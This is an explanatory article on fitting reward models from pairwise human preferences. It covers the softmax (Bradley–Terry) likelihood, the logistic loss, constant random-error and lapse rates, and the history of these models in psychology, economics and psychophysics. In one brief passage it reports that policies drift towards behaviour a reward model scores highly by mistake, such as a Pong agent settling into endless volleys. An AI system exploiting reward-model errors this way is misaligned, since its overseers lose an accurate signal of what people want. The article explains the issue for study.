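# Reward modelling from pairwise preferences: the softmax likelihood and the constant random-error rate

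## Pairwise labels, reward models and the logistic loss

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a piece of behaviour or a written answer a numerical score for how good it is. AI developers use reward models when they cannot write the goal as a formula. They train most reward models on pairwise labels, which a person makes by comparing two behaviours, or two answers to the same question, and marking the better one. A second system then learns to produce behaviour that gets a high score from the reward model. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

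People make mistakes when they label, so fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how those mistakes arise. The standard assumption is that the probability of a label depends on the difference between two predicted rewards through a softmax, so the probability of an error approaches zero as that difference grows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) added a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people also make mistakes on easy comparisons. The loss generally used today has no such term. Whether that matters depends first on how the loss handles a wrong label.

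### Why people compare instead of scoring

Suppose someone wants a robot to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and demonstrating the task may not work if the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. But a person watching the robot can usually recognise a good attempt, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that ability. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with text, too, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

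Labellers are asked to compare clips rather than score them because comparisons are easier to keep consistent. To give marks out of ten, a labeller has to apply the same scale across hundreds of clips, whereas comparing two clips requires no scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics.

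They also tested whether the reward model learned less well from comparisons than from numerical rewards, using a program in place of the human. In one condition the program gave the true total reward of each clip, and in the other it gave only which clip had more. On the robotics tasks the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict directly. On Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better.

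Comparisons are also quick to make. The contractors in that study watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per query on average, so a full experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

Labellers comparing language model responses often answer on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". As Lambert describes, developers usually reduce these grades to a choice between A and B before training. This discards the labeller's report of whether the pair was easy or hard to judge, so the reward model has to infer the difficulty.

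### What the reward model is for

In the 2017 method, three processes run at the same time. An agent acts in its environment and learns to maximise the predicted reward. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far. The agent's policy is trained without access to a true reward.

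The reward model for a language model is typically a copy of that language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers can use it to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers (best-of-N selection) or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes both uses. The reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

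That penalty hints at why errors in a reward model matter. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

### From two returns to a loss

A segment is a short clip of an agent's behaviour, made up of a sequence of observations and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts over its steps. The 2017 paper does not discount this sum, which treats the labeller as indifferent to when in the clip good things happen. For a language model, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, which is used as the return.

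The softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It raises e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each number and divides each result by the total. For two segments with returns a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

and dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. For pairs, the softmax is therefore the logistic function of the difference between its two inputs. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

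The reward gap, Δ, is the predicted return of the option labelled better minus that of the other. It is positive when the reward model ranks the pair as the labeller did and negative when it ranks them in the opposite order. The model assigns the label a probability of σ(Δ), an assumption about labels called the softmax likelihood.

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions, and the standard one is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label that actually came. For one label the loss is

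L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

Both forms appear in the literature, and Lambert shows that they are equal. Fitting a reward model means choosing the network's parameters to minimize the average of this loss, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

If two segments have predicted returns of 4 and 2, the model gives the first a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 of being preferred. If the labeller also chose the first, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If the labeller chose the second, Δ is −2, the model's probability for that label is 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. The two losses always differ by exactly the gap between the predicted returns, which is 2 here. When the gap is 10, the loss is almost 0 if the label agrees with the model's prediction and about 10 if it contradicts it.

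The labellers in the 2017 study could also call two clips equally good. The loss then counts half a label for each clip and is lowest when their predicted rewards are equal. Pairs that the labeller could not compare were excluded from the data.

This has changed little since. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the logistic loss as the default for reward models in RLHF, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the segment version, with one reward model for each user.

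### The gradient weight

A neural network learns by gradient descent: it computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. How hard a single label pushes on the predicted gap is minus the derivative of its loss with respect to Δ. Call this the gradient weight. For the logistic loss it is

−dL/dΔ = 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ),

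which is the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. In the example above, the agreeing label has a weight of 0.12 and the contradicting label a weight of 0.88. A label on a pair that the model scores as equal has a weight of 0.5. At a gap of 5 an agreeing label has a weight of 0.007, so the model has almost stopped learning from it, while a contradicting label on the same pair has a weight of 0.993.

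Because a segment's return is the unweighted sum of its predicted rewards, the gradient of the loss is equal in size for every step. One label raises the predicted reward at each step of the preferred segment and lowers it at each step of the other. Which step led to the preference can be determined only from further comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues annotate the same factor in their own loss with the words "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". That reading is fair as long as the label is right. If the labeller pressed the wrong key on an easy pair, the reward estimate was correct, but the label still gets nearly full weight and moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The factor σ(−Δ) does not distinguish between the two cases. It never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of one bad label, but the weight on that label does not shrink however far apart the two options are.

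### What the labels leave undetermined

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each Δ, the loss and the gradient unchanged. With segments, the constant can be added to each step's reward, provided that both segments have the same number of steps. With language models, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts also leave the best policy unchanged when training includes the usual drift penalty.

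Developers therefore pick a zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that demonstrations written by its labellers averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A reader can't tell whether a score of −3 indicates a bad answer without knowing which convention applies.

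Pairwise labels can't determine the scale of the rewards separately from how noisy the labellers are. If people choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, the softmax likelihood gives a reward gap Δ of 2. If we assumed that labellers were twice as noisy, we could replace σ(Δ) with σ(Δ/2) and infer a gap of 4 from the same labels. Both models fit equally well, and no number of comparisons could decide between them. Bierlaire makes the same point in *Derivation of the logit model* about models of consumer choice, which use the same formula with an explicit scale parameter multiplying the utilities. The data identify only the product of the parameter and the utilities, so it is common to set the parameter to 1. As the parameter falls to zero, people become equally likely to choose either option, and as it grows without limit, the probability that they choose the better one approaches 1.

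Setting the scale to 1 is therefore an assumption about noise. It also fixes the unit of reward, so that each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, about 2.7. Raw gaps from two reward models are therefore not comparable, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides each model's rewards by their standard deviation before comparing margins. If every label in a dataset agrees with one consistent ranking, no finite scale is best, because stretching all the gaps always lowers the loss. Disagreement among the labels limits how large the gaps become, so changing how a model accounts for that disagreement changes the gaps it learns.

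Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs with the logistic loss and no separate reward model. The freedom to shift rewards prompt by prompt makes this possible. In DPO, the reward of an answer is a constant β times the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. Δ is the difference between two such rewards, so everything above about the loss and its gradient weight still applies.

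### Two kinds of error

Labellers make some mistakes less often as the reward gap between two options grows. They will disagree about two summaries of nearly equal quality, and the same person may choose differently on another day, but they will hardly ever prefer a summary of the wrong article. The softmax likelihood already includes this kind of error, because the probability of choosing the worse option is σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward gap, and this shrinks towards zero as Δ grows.

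Other mistakes occur at the same rate on easy and hard pairs, because they don't depend on how much better one option is. For example, the labeller may look away, mix up left and right, or rush through the last pairs before a break.

There are two common ways to put a number on the constant kind. The random-response rate λ is the probability that a labeller ignores both options and answers by a fair coin flip. Writing p for the probability that an attentive labeller would choose a given option, the probability with random answers included is

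(1 − λ)p + λ/2.

With p = σ(Δ) this is the mixture likelihood. The flip rate ε is the probability that a label comes out reversed, whatever it would have been. The same option then gets the label with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The two expressions agree for every p when ε = λ/2. A random answer matches the one the labeller would have given anyway half of the time, so only half of the random answers reverse the label. If 10% of answers are random, 5% of labels are flipped. The phrase "a 10% error rate" can refer to either quantity, and confusing them misstates the amount of noise by a factor of two. The conversion stops at λ = 1, where the flip rate is one half, because a labeller who reverses more labels than that is reliably choosing the worse option, which random answering cannot produce.

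The table gives the probability that a label goes to the worse option, first under the softmax likelihood alone and then with λ = 0.10.

| Size of the reward gap | Softmax only | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% |

The two models' predictions barely differ on close pairs, so a modest number of labels would not be enough to distinguish them. At a reward gap of 10, the probability of a wrong label is about 1 in 22,000 under the softmax likelihood alone and about 1 in 20 with the constant random-error rate.

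Many bad labels belong to neither kind. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or who reward confidence in a wrong answer. These errors consistently favour the same kinds of response, so a random-response term doesn't correct for them, and a reward model will learn them as if they were part of what people want.

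## 1927 to 1977: where the softmax comes from and what it assumes

The softmax likelihood is decades older than reward modelling. Psychologists, statisticians and economists each derived it using a different explanation of why people sometimes choose the worse option. None of these derivations allows for a person who answers without regard to the options.

### Thurstone's noisy values

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. People who compare the same two specimens repeatedly do not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that a specimen evokes a slightly different value each time someone looks at it, and that the person picks whichever specimen evokes the larger value at the time. People therefore choose the worse specimen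 when this random variation reverses the order.

Thurstone used a normal curve for the noise. He presented this as a definition, spacing the scale so that the values one observer gets from one specimen form a normal curve. An experimenter can then test whether the same spacing also produces a normal curve for the other specimens. Thurstone also suggested trying triangular and other shapes.

Suppose that two specimens have typical values u₁ and u₂, that their noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and that the two errors have correlation r. The difference between the two values is then also normal, and the probability of preferring the first specimen is

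P = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This has too many unknowns to be usable. If every pair has its own correlation, each observed proportion brings a new unknown with it, and the experimenter can never catch up. Thurstone therefore worked through five cases with successively stronger simplifications. In the simplest, Case V, all specimens have equally large, uncorrelated noise, and each specimen needs only one number:

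P = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / √2 ),

with the standard deviation of the noise as the unit. If 84% of judgments favour one drawing over another, the two are 1.41 units apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal noise to prove the most useful. The softmax makes the same simplifications as Case V.

This theory does not define a correct answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that the proportions measure how often judgments are similar, because there is no outside standard for checking judgments of a quality like excellence. When reward modellers call a label wrong, they mean that it contradicts the order of the underlying values, which nobody observes.

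### Strengths, odds and Luce's axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described pairwise comparisons without any noisy values. They gave each option a positive strength p and set the probability of choosing i over j to

P = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Ernst Zermelo had already studied this formula in the 1920s as a way of rating players in a tournament. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. If we write each strength as exp(reward), the formula becomes the softmax, so a reward is the logarithm of a strength. The formula implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, and so differences in reward add. For example, if people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

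R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks on offer, the axiom requires the ratio to stay at 2 to 1 when milk is added. Rodríguez, in his lecture notes, describes the axiom as a simple requirement that the odds between two alternatives not depend on the rest of the choice set. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

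To derive the formula, take any option as a reference and let v_i be the odds of choosing option i over it. Those odds are the same in every set by the axiom, so the odds of i over j are v_i / v_j. The probabilities within a set add up to 1, so the probability of choosing i is v_i divided by the sum of the v's in the set. With two options, this is Bradley and Terry's formula.

Luce's axiom and Thurstone's noisy values give almost the same predictions for pairs, though they look unrelated. Luce's book included a table showing how close the predictions are, as Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. For pairs, the axiom is equivalent to a Thurstone model in which the difference between the two errors follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that no other curve gives this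 equivalence.

### Gumbel noise

That left open which noise distribution on each value would make the difference logistic. Economists call the general framework random utility theory. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random term, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. According to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), Marschak and Block brought Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960. They proved that every Luce model can be reproduced by some random utility model, but their proof did not construct the noise.

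Holman and Marley supplied it. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which P(X < x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott calls it the double exponential and McFadden calls it the Weibull, which can confuse readers who know that name for a different distribution.

To see why it works, start with a random waiting time Y that exceeds y with probability e^(−y). Its negative logarithm, X = −log Y, has a Gumbel distribution, because −log Y is below x exactly when Y is above e^(−x). Now let two options have utilities that differ by d = u₁ − u₂, with independent Gumbel terms X₁ and X₂. The first option wins when X₂ − X₁ < d. Since X₂ − X₁ = log(Y₁/Y₂), this is the same as Y₁ < e^d·Y₂. If Y₂ equals y, that happens with probability 1 − exp(−e^d·y). Averaging over all values of y gives

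P = ∫₀^∞ e^(−y) · [1 − exp(−e^d·y)] dy = 1 − 1/(1 + e^d) = σ(d).

This holds for every d, so the difference between two Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution. The same argument with more than two options gives the full softmax.

Yellott showed that Gumbel noise is not the only kind that produces the softmax for pairs, though he found the other distributions "not at all appealing". If people also choose among three options at a time, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom. Most reward models are fitted to pairs, so the assumption that matters is that the difference between the two options' noise is logistic. Their labels cannot be used to tell whether the noise on each option is Gumbel.

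Yellott also gave a reason to expect Gumbel noise. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, the total probability of choosing coffee should not change. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus log k, so the extra cups raise all three drinks by the same amount and leave their choice probabilities unchanged. Among independent noise terms with a common distribution, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

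The random utility model has two interpretations. In one, a single person draws fresh noise at every choice. In the other, each person has fixed preferences and the experimenter draws people at random. McFadden, whose working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) helped bring the formula into applied economics, used both and noted that they are formally equivalent. So if 12% of labels go to the lower-scoring answer, the softmax fits equally well whether every labeller slips occasionally or 12% of labellers sincerely prefer that answer.

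*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the random utility framework to reward models. Its reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over quality scores, and the probability of a preference is the chance that a score drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. The main text presents the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which the scores are Gumbel with a fixed shape. The proof in the appendix instead assumes that the score difference is logistic, centred on the reward gap and with a scale of 1, which is a more general condition for pairs by Yellott's result. Allowing other distributions is useful because one with two peaks can represent an answer that some annotators rate highly and others rate poorly.

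### What the softmax assumes

Each of the model's assumptions fails in some easily imagined case. One assumption is that a single number sums up each option. Suppose a labeller prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. From best to worst, three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. The labeller then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

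*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows that the softmax holds exactly when, for every cycle of options, the product of the choice probabilities in one direction equals the product in the other. If each preference in the cycle above has a 60% majority, the products are 0.216 and 0.064, so the model fails. A preference dataset with only two answers to each prompt contains no cycles, so some set of rewards will fit any proportions between 0 and 1. Such data can contradict the softmax only if the rewards are restricted further, for example by using a reward network that has to score similar answers alike.

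The probability also has to depend only on the reward gap. If 55% of labellers pick the left of two identical answers, the model is wrong, because it predicts 50%. It also predicts the same split for returns of 2 and 1 as for returns of 102 and 101, although a person watching the clips could tell two goals from one more easily than 102 from 101. If scores could be chosen freely, the model could fit this by putting high scores closer together. This is harder with returns, because each is a sum of rewards over a clip.

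The softmax also assumes that errors are independent and the same size on every pair. Thurstone had already pointed out that an ambiguous specimen evokes more widely scattered values than a clear one. In his units, a gap of 2 leads to 92% agreement when both options have noise of size 1. If one of them is a long proof that labellers can barely follow, with noise of size 3, agreement falls to 74%. A reward model that assumes equal noise can only fit this lower agreement as a smaller difference in quality.

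Some dependence between errors is harmless. In Thurstone's example, a labeller in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and Yellott shows that adding the same random term to every option cancels out of the comparison. Dependence becomes a problem when the options in some pairs share more of their errors than the options in other pairs, which is the case Debreu's objection starts from.

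The softmax likelihood also usually puts all labellers on one scale. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group of judges unless it was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. But pooling can cause problems even when labellers agree on every reward, if they differ in care. Suppose half of them choose the better option with probability σ(2Δ) and the other half with probability σ(Δ/2), where Δ is the reward gap. At a gap of 1, the pooled group picks the worse option 25% of the time. A single logistic curve matched to that error rate predicts 1.2% errors at a gap of 4, but the group makes 6%, nearly all from the careless half.

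Finally, the model assumes that the odds of an error fall as exp(−Δ). A labeller who hits the wrong key on one comparison in fifty, however easy the pair, breaks this assumption. Psychologists who study perception call the frequency of such errors the lapse rate.

### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's axiom mishandles similar options. McFadden illustrates the problem with a pony and two bicycles. Suppose people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle, and someone adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. Those who wanted a pony still want one, so the pony should keep half of the choices and each bicycle should get a quarter. But Luce's axiom requires the odds between the pony and the first bicycle to stay even, so each option gets a third, and the bicycles' combined share rises from a half to two thirds.

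This objection applies only to choices among three or more options. The axiom is "vacuous for binary choice", as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm put it, because it relates choices from a set to choices from its subsets, and a pair has no smaller subset that offers a choice. A reward model fitted to pairs therefore never makes the prediction that Debreu attacked. A model fitted to labellers' choices from three or more answers could make it, if its loss used the softmax over the whole set.

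The similarity behind the objection still causes errors with pairs. If the second bicycle in McFadden's example is the first one with a free bell attached, nearly everyone prefers it to the one without. But each bicycle gets about half of the choices against the pony, since a bell will hardly change the mind of someone who wants a pony. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit all three results, because in that model even odds between each bicycle and the pony imply even odds between the two bicycles.

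Thurstone's general equation can fit them because it has a term for the correlation between errors. If the noise on each item has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.5 leads to 64% agreement when the errors are uncorrelated and 87% when their correlation is 0.9. Similarly, when two drafts differ in a single sentence, labellers may agree strongly on which is better even though the difference in quality is small. The softmax will turn that agreement into a large reward gap.

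### The tails of the error curve

The normal and logistic curves are hard to tell apart in the middle. Yellott describes a large set of pairwise data that Dawkins published in 1969. The normal model, Luce's axiom and Dawkins's own model all fitted it very well. In Dawkins's model, people sometimes choose by a coin flip, but only when both options pass a threshold of acceptability. The flips become rarer as the gap between the options grows, so the error rate still falls to zero.

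The curves differ most on easy pairs. McFadden lists another alternative, the arctan model, which comes from Cauchy-distributed noise and so allows far more extreme errors. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse option under each model, with all three curves scaled to have the same slope at a gap of zero.

| Reward gap | Normal | Logistic | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 26.9% | 28.8% |
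| 3 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 0.009% | 0.25% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000002% | 0.0045% | 4.0% |

The normal curve falls much faster than the logistic one because its exponent contains the square of the gap. None of the three curves has a floor, meaning a positive level that the error probability never goes below, although over the range in the table the arctan curve could be mistaken for having one. At a gap of 100, its error probability is 0.4%, while a constant flip rate of 5% would still produce 5% errors. Noise with heavier tails can slow the fall in errors, but the error probability still approaches zero as the gap grows, as long as people always pick the option with the higher noisy value and the noise has the same distribution whatever the gap.

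### Why the formula stayed in use

The logistic curve is easy to fit. The log-likelihood of a label, log σ(Δ), is strictly concave in the gap because its second derivative, −σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), is negative everywhere. In the economists' models, where utility is a weighted sum of measured features, any local maximum of the total log-likelihood is therefore also the global maximum. McFadden adds that the curvature does not depend on which option people chose, which also helps fitting programs run efficiently. The guarantee about maxima does not hold for a neural network, because the gaps are not linear in its parameters, but the loss is still convex in the gaps.

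The normal curve also has a concave log-likelihood, but in the 1970s it was hard to use for choices among many options. McFadden reports that computing the probabilities for correlated normal errors was elementary for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the logit model "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity" but considered its independence property quite unrealistic in many situations. They proposed a normal model with correlated errors that was feasible to compute.

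None of this favours the logistic curve when people compare only two options, since a computer can evaluate Φ almost as easily as σ. For reward models, the logistic curve's advantage is its simple, bounded gradient weight. With the normal curve from the table, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 10 would have a gradient weight of about 4, which would keep growing with the gap. So although the softmax treats a wrong label on an easy pair as nearly impossible, it gives that label less influence than Thurstone's curve would.

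A fit can also avoid assuming any particular error curve. McFadden describes a method by Charles Manski that finds the weights that give the chosen option the higher score in as many observed choices as possible. The method ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a wrong label carries the same penalty on an easy pair as on a hard one. But it uses data less efficiently, and a count of correct predictions has no useful gradient for training a neural network.

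The mixture likelihood has a gradient, but its logarithm is not concave. With a random-response rate of λ, the probability of a label never falls below λ/2, so the log-likelihood levels off as the reward gap becomes very negative. Its slope must then increase as the curve goes from nearly flat to rising, whereas the slope of a concave function never increases.

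## 1994 to 2022: constant error rates in experiments on human choice

Psychologists who study perception encountered errors unrelated to difficulty long before anyone trained a reward model. In a typical experiment, an observer looks at two brief displays and says which one contained a faint pattern. The experimenter repeats this at several levels of contrast and plots the proportion of correct answers against contrast, producing a curve called the psychometric function. The curve should reach 100% at high contrast, but it often stops a little short because observers sometimes blink or press the wrong button.

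### The psychometric function and the mixture likelihood

Wichmann and Hill (2001) write the probability of a correct answer at stimulus strength x as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − ℓ)·F(x),

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the success rate when there is nothing to see, which is ½ with two alternatives. The lapse rate ℓ is the proportion of errors that remains however strong the stimulus becomes. (Psychophysicists usually write it as λ, but ℓ avoids a clash with the random-response rate.)

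With two alternatives, this is the mixture likelihood in another notation. An attentive observer is correct with probability ½ + ½F(x), and putting that in place of σ(Δ) gives

(1 − λ)(½ + ½F(x)) + λ/2 = ½ + (½ − λ/2)·F(x),

which is the formula above with γ = ½ and ℓ = λ/2. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, derive the curve this way, as a mixture of attentive answers and guesses.

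Their lapse probability is the rate of guessing, λ, whereas Wichmann and Hill's is the rate of errors from guessing, λ/2. *Psychophysical measurements in children* follows the first usage, so a lapse rate of 5% lowers the ceiling to 97.5%. Under Wichmann and Hill's definition, the same rate lowers it to 95%. That definition also covers mishaps that don't end in a guess, such as a response that comes too late and always counts as an error.

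Stimulus strength corresponds to the reward gap. The experimenter sets the stimulus and knows the right answer, but someone fitting a reward model has to learn the gap from the same labels that contain the errors.

### One wrong answer on an easy trial

Before 2001, experimenters often left lapses out. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) wrote in *Fitting the psychometric function* that experimenters who did not estimate the lapse rate set it to zero or a small constant, often without checking whether the value was right.

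Wichmann and Hill illustrate the effect of ignoring lapses with a hypothetical observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials. In the block with the strongest stimulus, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong, which lowers the score for that block from 100% to 98%. In a fit that assumes no lapses, changing this one answer out of 300 reduces the estimated slope of the curve from 1.045 to 0.560. When the lapse rate ℓ is also fitted, the estimated slope is 1.062 and ℓ is 1.4%.

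The cause is the logarithm, which also appears in a reward model's loss. A wrong answer adds log(1 − ψ) to the log-likelihood, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the predicted success rate ψ approaches 1. With the curve's ceiling fixed at 100%, the only way to make the error less improbable is to flatten the curve, even if it then fits the other trials badly. The equivalent in a reward model is to shrink the predicted gaps in reward.

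*Fitting psychometric functions*, a supplement to a study of stereo vision, describes an experiment in which the subject judged whether a target looked near or far. The experimenters varied the target's disparity, the difference in its position between the two eyes' images. Suppose the subject's true threshold was 0.2 arcminutes. At 5 arcminutes, 25 times the threshold, the subject pressed the wrong button once in ten trials. On the normal curve that the experimenters were fitting, the log-probability of that error is about −317, and their software returned minus infinity. Without a lapse term, the fit has to greatly overestimate the threshold to account for this one error. When the experimenters added a lapse term by assuming that 1% of answers were random, the log-probability of the error was −5.3, and the trials near zero disparity determined the threshold as they should.

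A logistic curve with the same slope at its centre would have given the error a log-probability of about −40, which is far less extreme than −317 but still enough to outweigh many ordinary trials.

The supplement reports that any lapse rate between 0.05% and 5% gave a very similar threshold. This is reasonable when the problem trial lies so far above the threshold, because the lapse term only has to make the error possible. A wrong assumption about the curve's ceiling is more likely to distort the slope if many trials fall where the curve is approaching that ceiling.

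### How large the bias was in simulations

Wichmann and Hill acknowledged that their one-blink example might look exaggerated because they had placed the strongest stimulus far from the others. They therefore simulated 672,000 experiments with known parameters. Every simulated observer had a threshold of 8.85 and a slope of 0.118, in arbitrary units, and judged each of six stimulus levels 20 to 160 times. The true lapse rate ranged from 0 to 5%. Wichmann and Hill tested seven placements of the stimuli that a laboratory might use, some with mostly hard trials and others with mostly easy ones. They fixed ℓ at zero in half of the fits and let it vary between 0 and 6% in the other half.

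The fits that assumed no lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%. Their thresholds were off by up to about 8% of the stimulus range, compared with about 4% when the lapse rate ℓ could vary. The errors were largest when the stimulus placement included very easy trials. The fits that let ℓ vary gave essentially unbiased estimates with at least 480 trials. With only 120 trials they slightly overestimated the slope, and for true lapse rates up to 2% this error was at least as large as the one from ignoring lapses.

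Ignoring lapses had worse consequences when experimenters collected more data. The bias stayed about the same while the random scatter shrank, so experimenters became more confident in a wrong value. With 960 trials, the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval.

Wichmann and Hill also tried fixing ℓ at a value above zero. This worked only when the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value. In Wichmann's experiments, the fitted lapse rate of a single observer ranged from 0 to 5%, so no fixed value would have suited all of that observer's sessions.

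Letting ℓ vary did not produce a good estimate of ℓ, because lapses are rare and those on hard trials can't be distinguished from ordinary errors. Wichmann and Hill accepted this because they wanted to estimate the threshold and slope, and used ℓ only to keep lapses from biasing those estimates.

### Why slope and lapse rate are hard to separate

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and agreed that assuming no lapses biases the fit. But contrary to Wichmann and Hill's result, he found that letting ℓ vary as they recommended left a significant and systematic bias in both threshold and slope. Prins explains in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias was especially strong when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. Such a method picks each stimulus based on earlier answers, to learn as much as possible about the threshold or slope, and may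 present few trials near the ceiling. Letting the lapse rate vary when fitting the data afterwards could even make the bias worse.

When the data come from the middle of the curve, a steep curve with a low ceiling is hard to distinguish from a shallower curve with a high ceiling. This is also true of preference labels. The table gives the percentage of labels that go to the worse option under two models. One includes 10% random answers, and the other has no random answers but multiplies every reward gap by 0.87.

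| Reward gap | With 10% random answers | No random answers, gaps 13% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.02% |

At a gap of 2, an experimenter would need about 8,000 labels before the two predictions differed by two standard errors. At a gap of 10, a hundred labels are usually enough, because the first model predicts about five errors and the second predicts that there will almost always be none. This assumes that the experimenter knows the gaps, as a psychophysicist knows the contrast of a stimulus.

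The web page *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, from the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, works through a case with 3,000 simulated trials. The simulated observer never lapsed, but even the strongest stimulus was so weak that the observer was right only 87% of the time. The best fit had a lapse rate of 6.6% and a slope of 1.27, although the true values were 0 and 1. The true and fitted curves nearly coincide within the range of stimuli in the experiment, but at five times the strongest stimulus, the true curve predicts 99.7% correct and the fitted one 93.4%. The 3,000 trials only slightly narrowed the range of plausible lapse rates.

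Palamedes recommends adding "free trials", with a stimulus so strong that any error is almost certainly a lapse. These trials fix the ceiling, so the other trials can determine the slope. Another remedy is to assume that a person is equally careless in every condition and estimate one lapse rate from all of their data. Prins also developed an adaptive method that presents very easy stimuli only when they are the best way to learn about the threshold or slope, which avoids using trials to measure the lapse rate for its own sake.

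Experimenters who work with children often include such trials, called catch trials, but they can learn little from a short series. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16, and most made no errors. A participant who answers at random 10% of the time will get an easy trial wrong 5% of the time, and so has a 44% chance of making no error in 16. A single error in 16 gives an estimated random-response rate of 12.5%. Experimenters can learn more by pooling catch trials across many people, provided that these people are about equally attentive.

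### Trembles in economics

Economists came to use constant error rates through theories of choice under risk. Expected utility theory, for example, values a lottery by adding up the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by its probability. A person with fixed preferences should then choose the same lottery whenever the same pair comes up. But when experiments repeat a pair, 15% to 30% of choices commonly switch.

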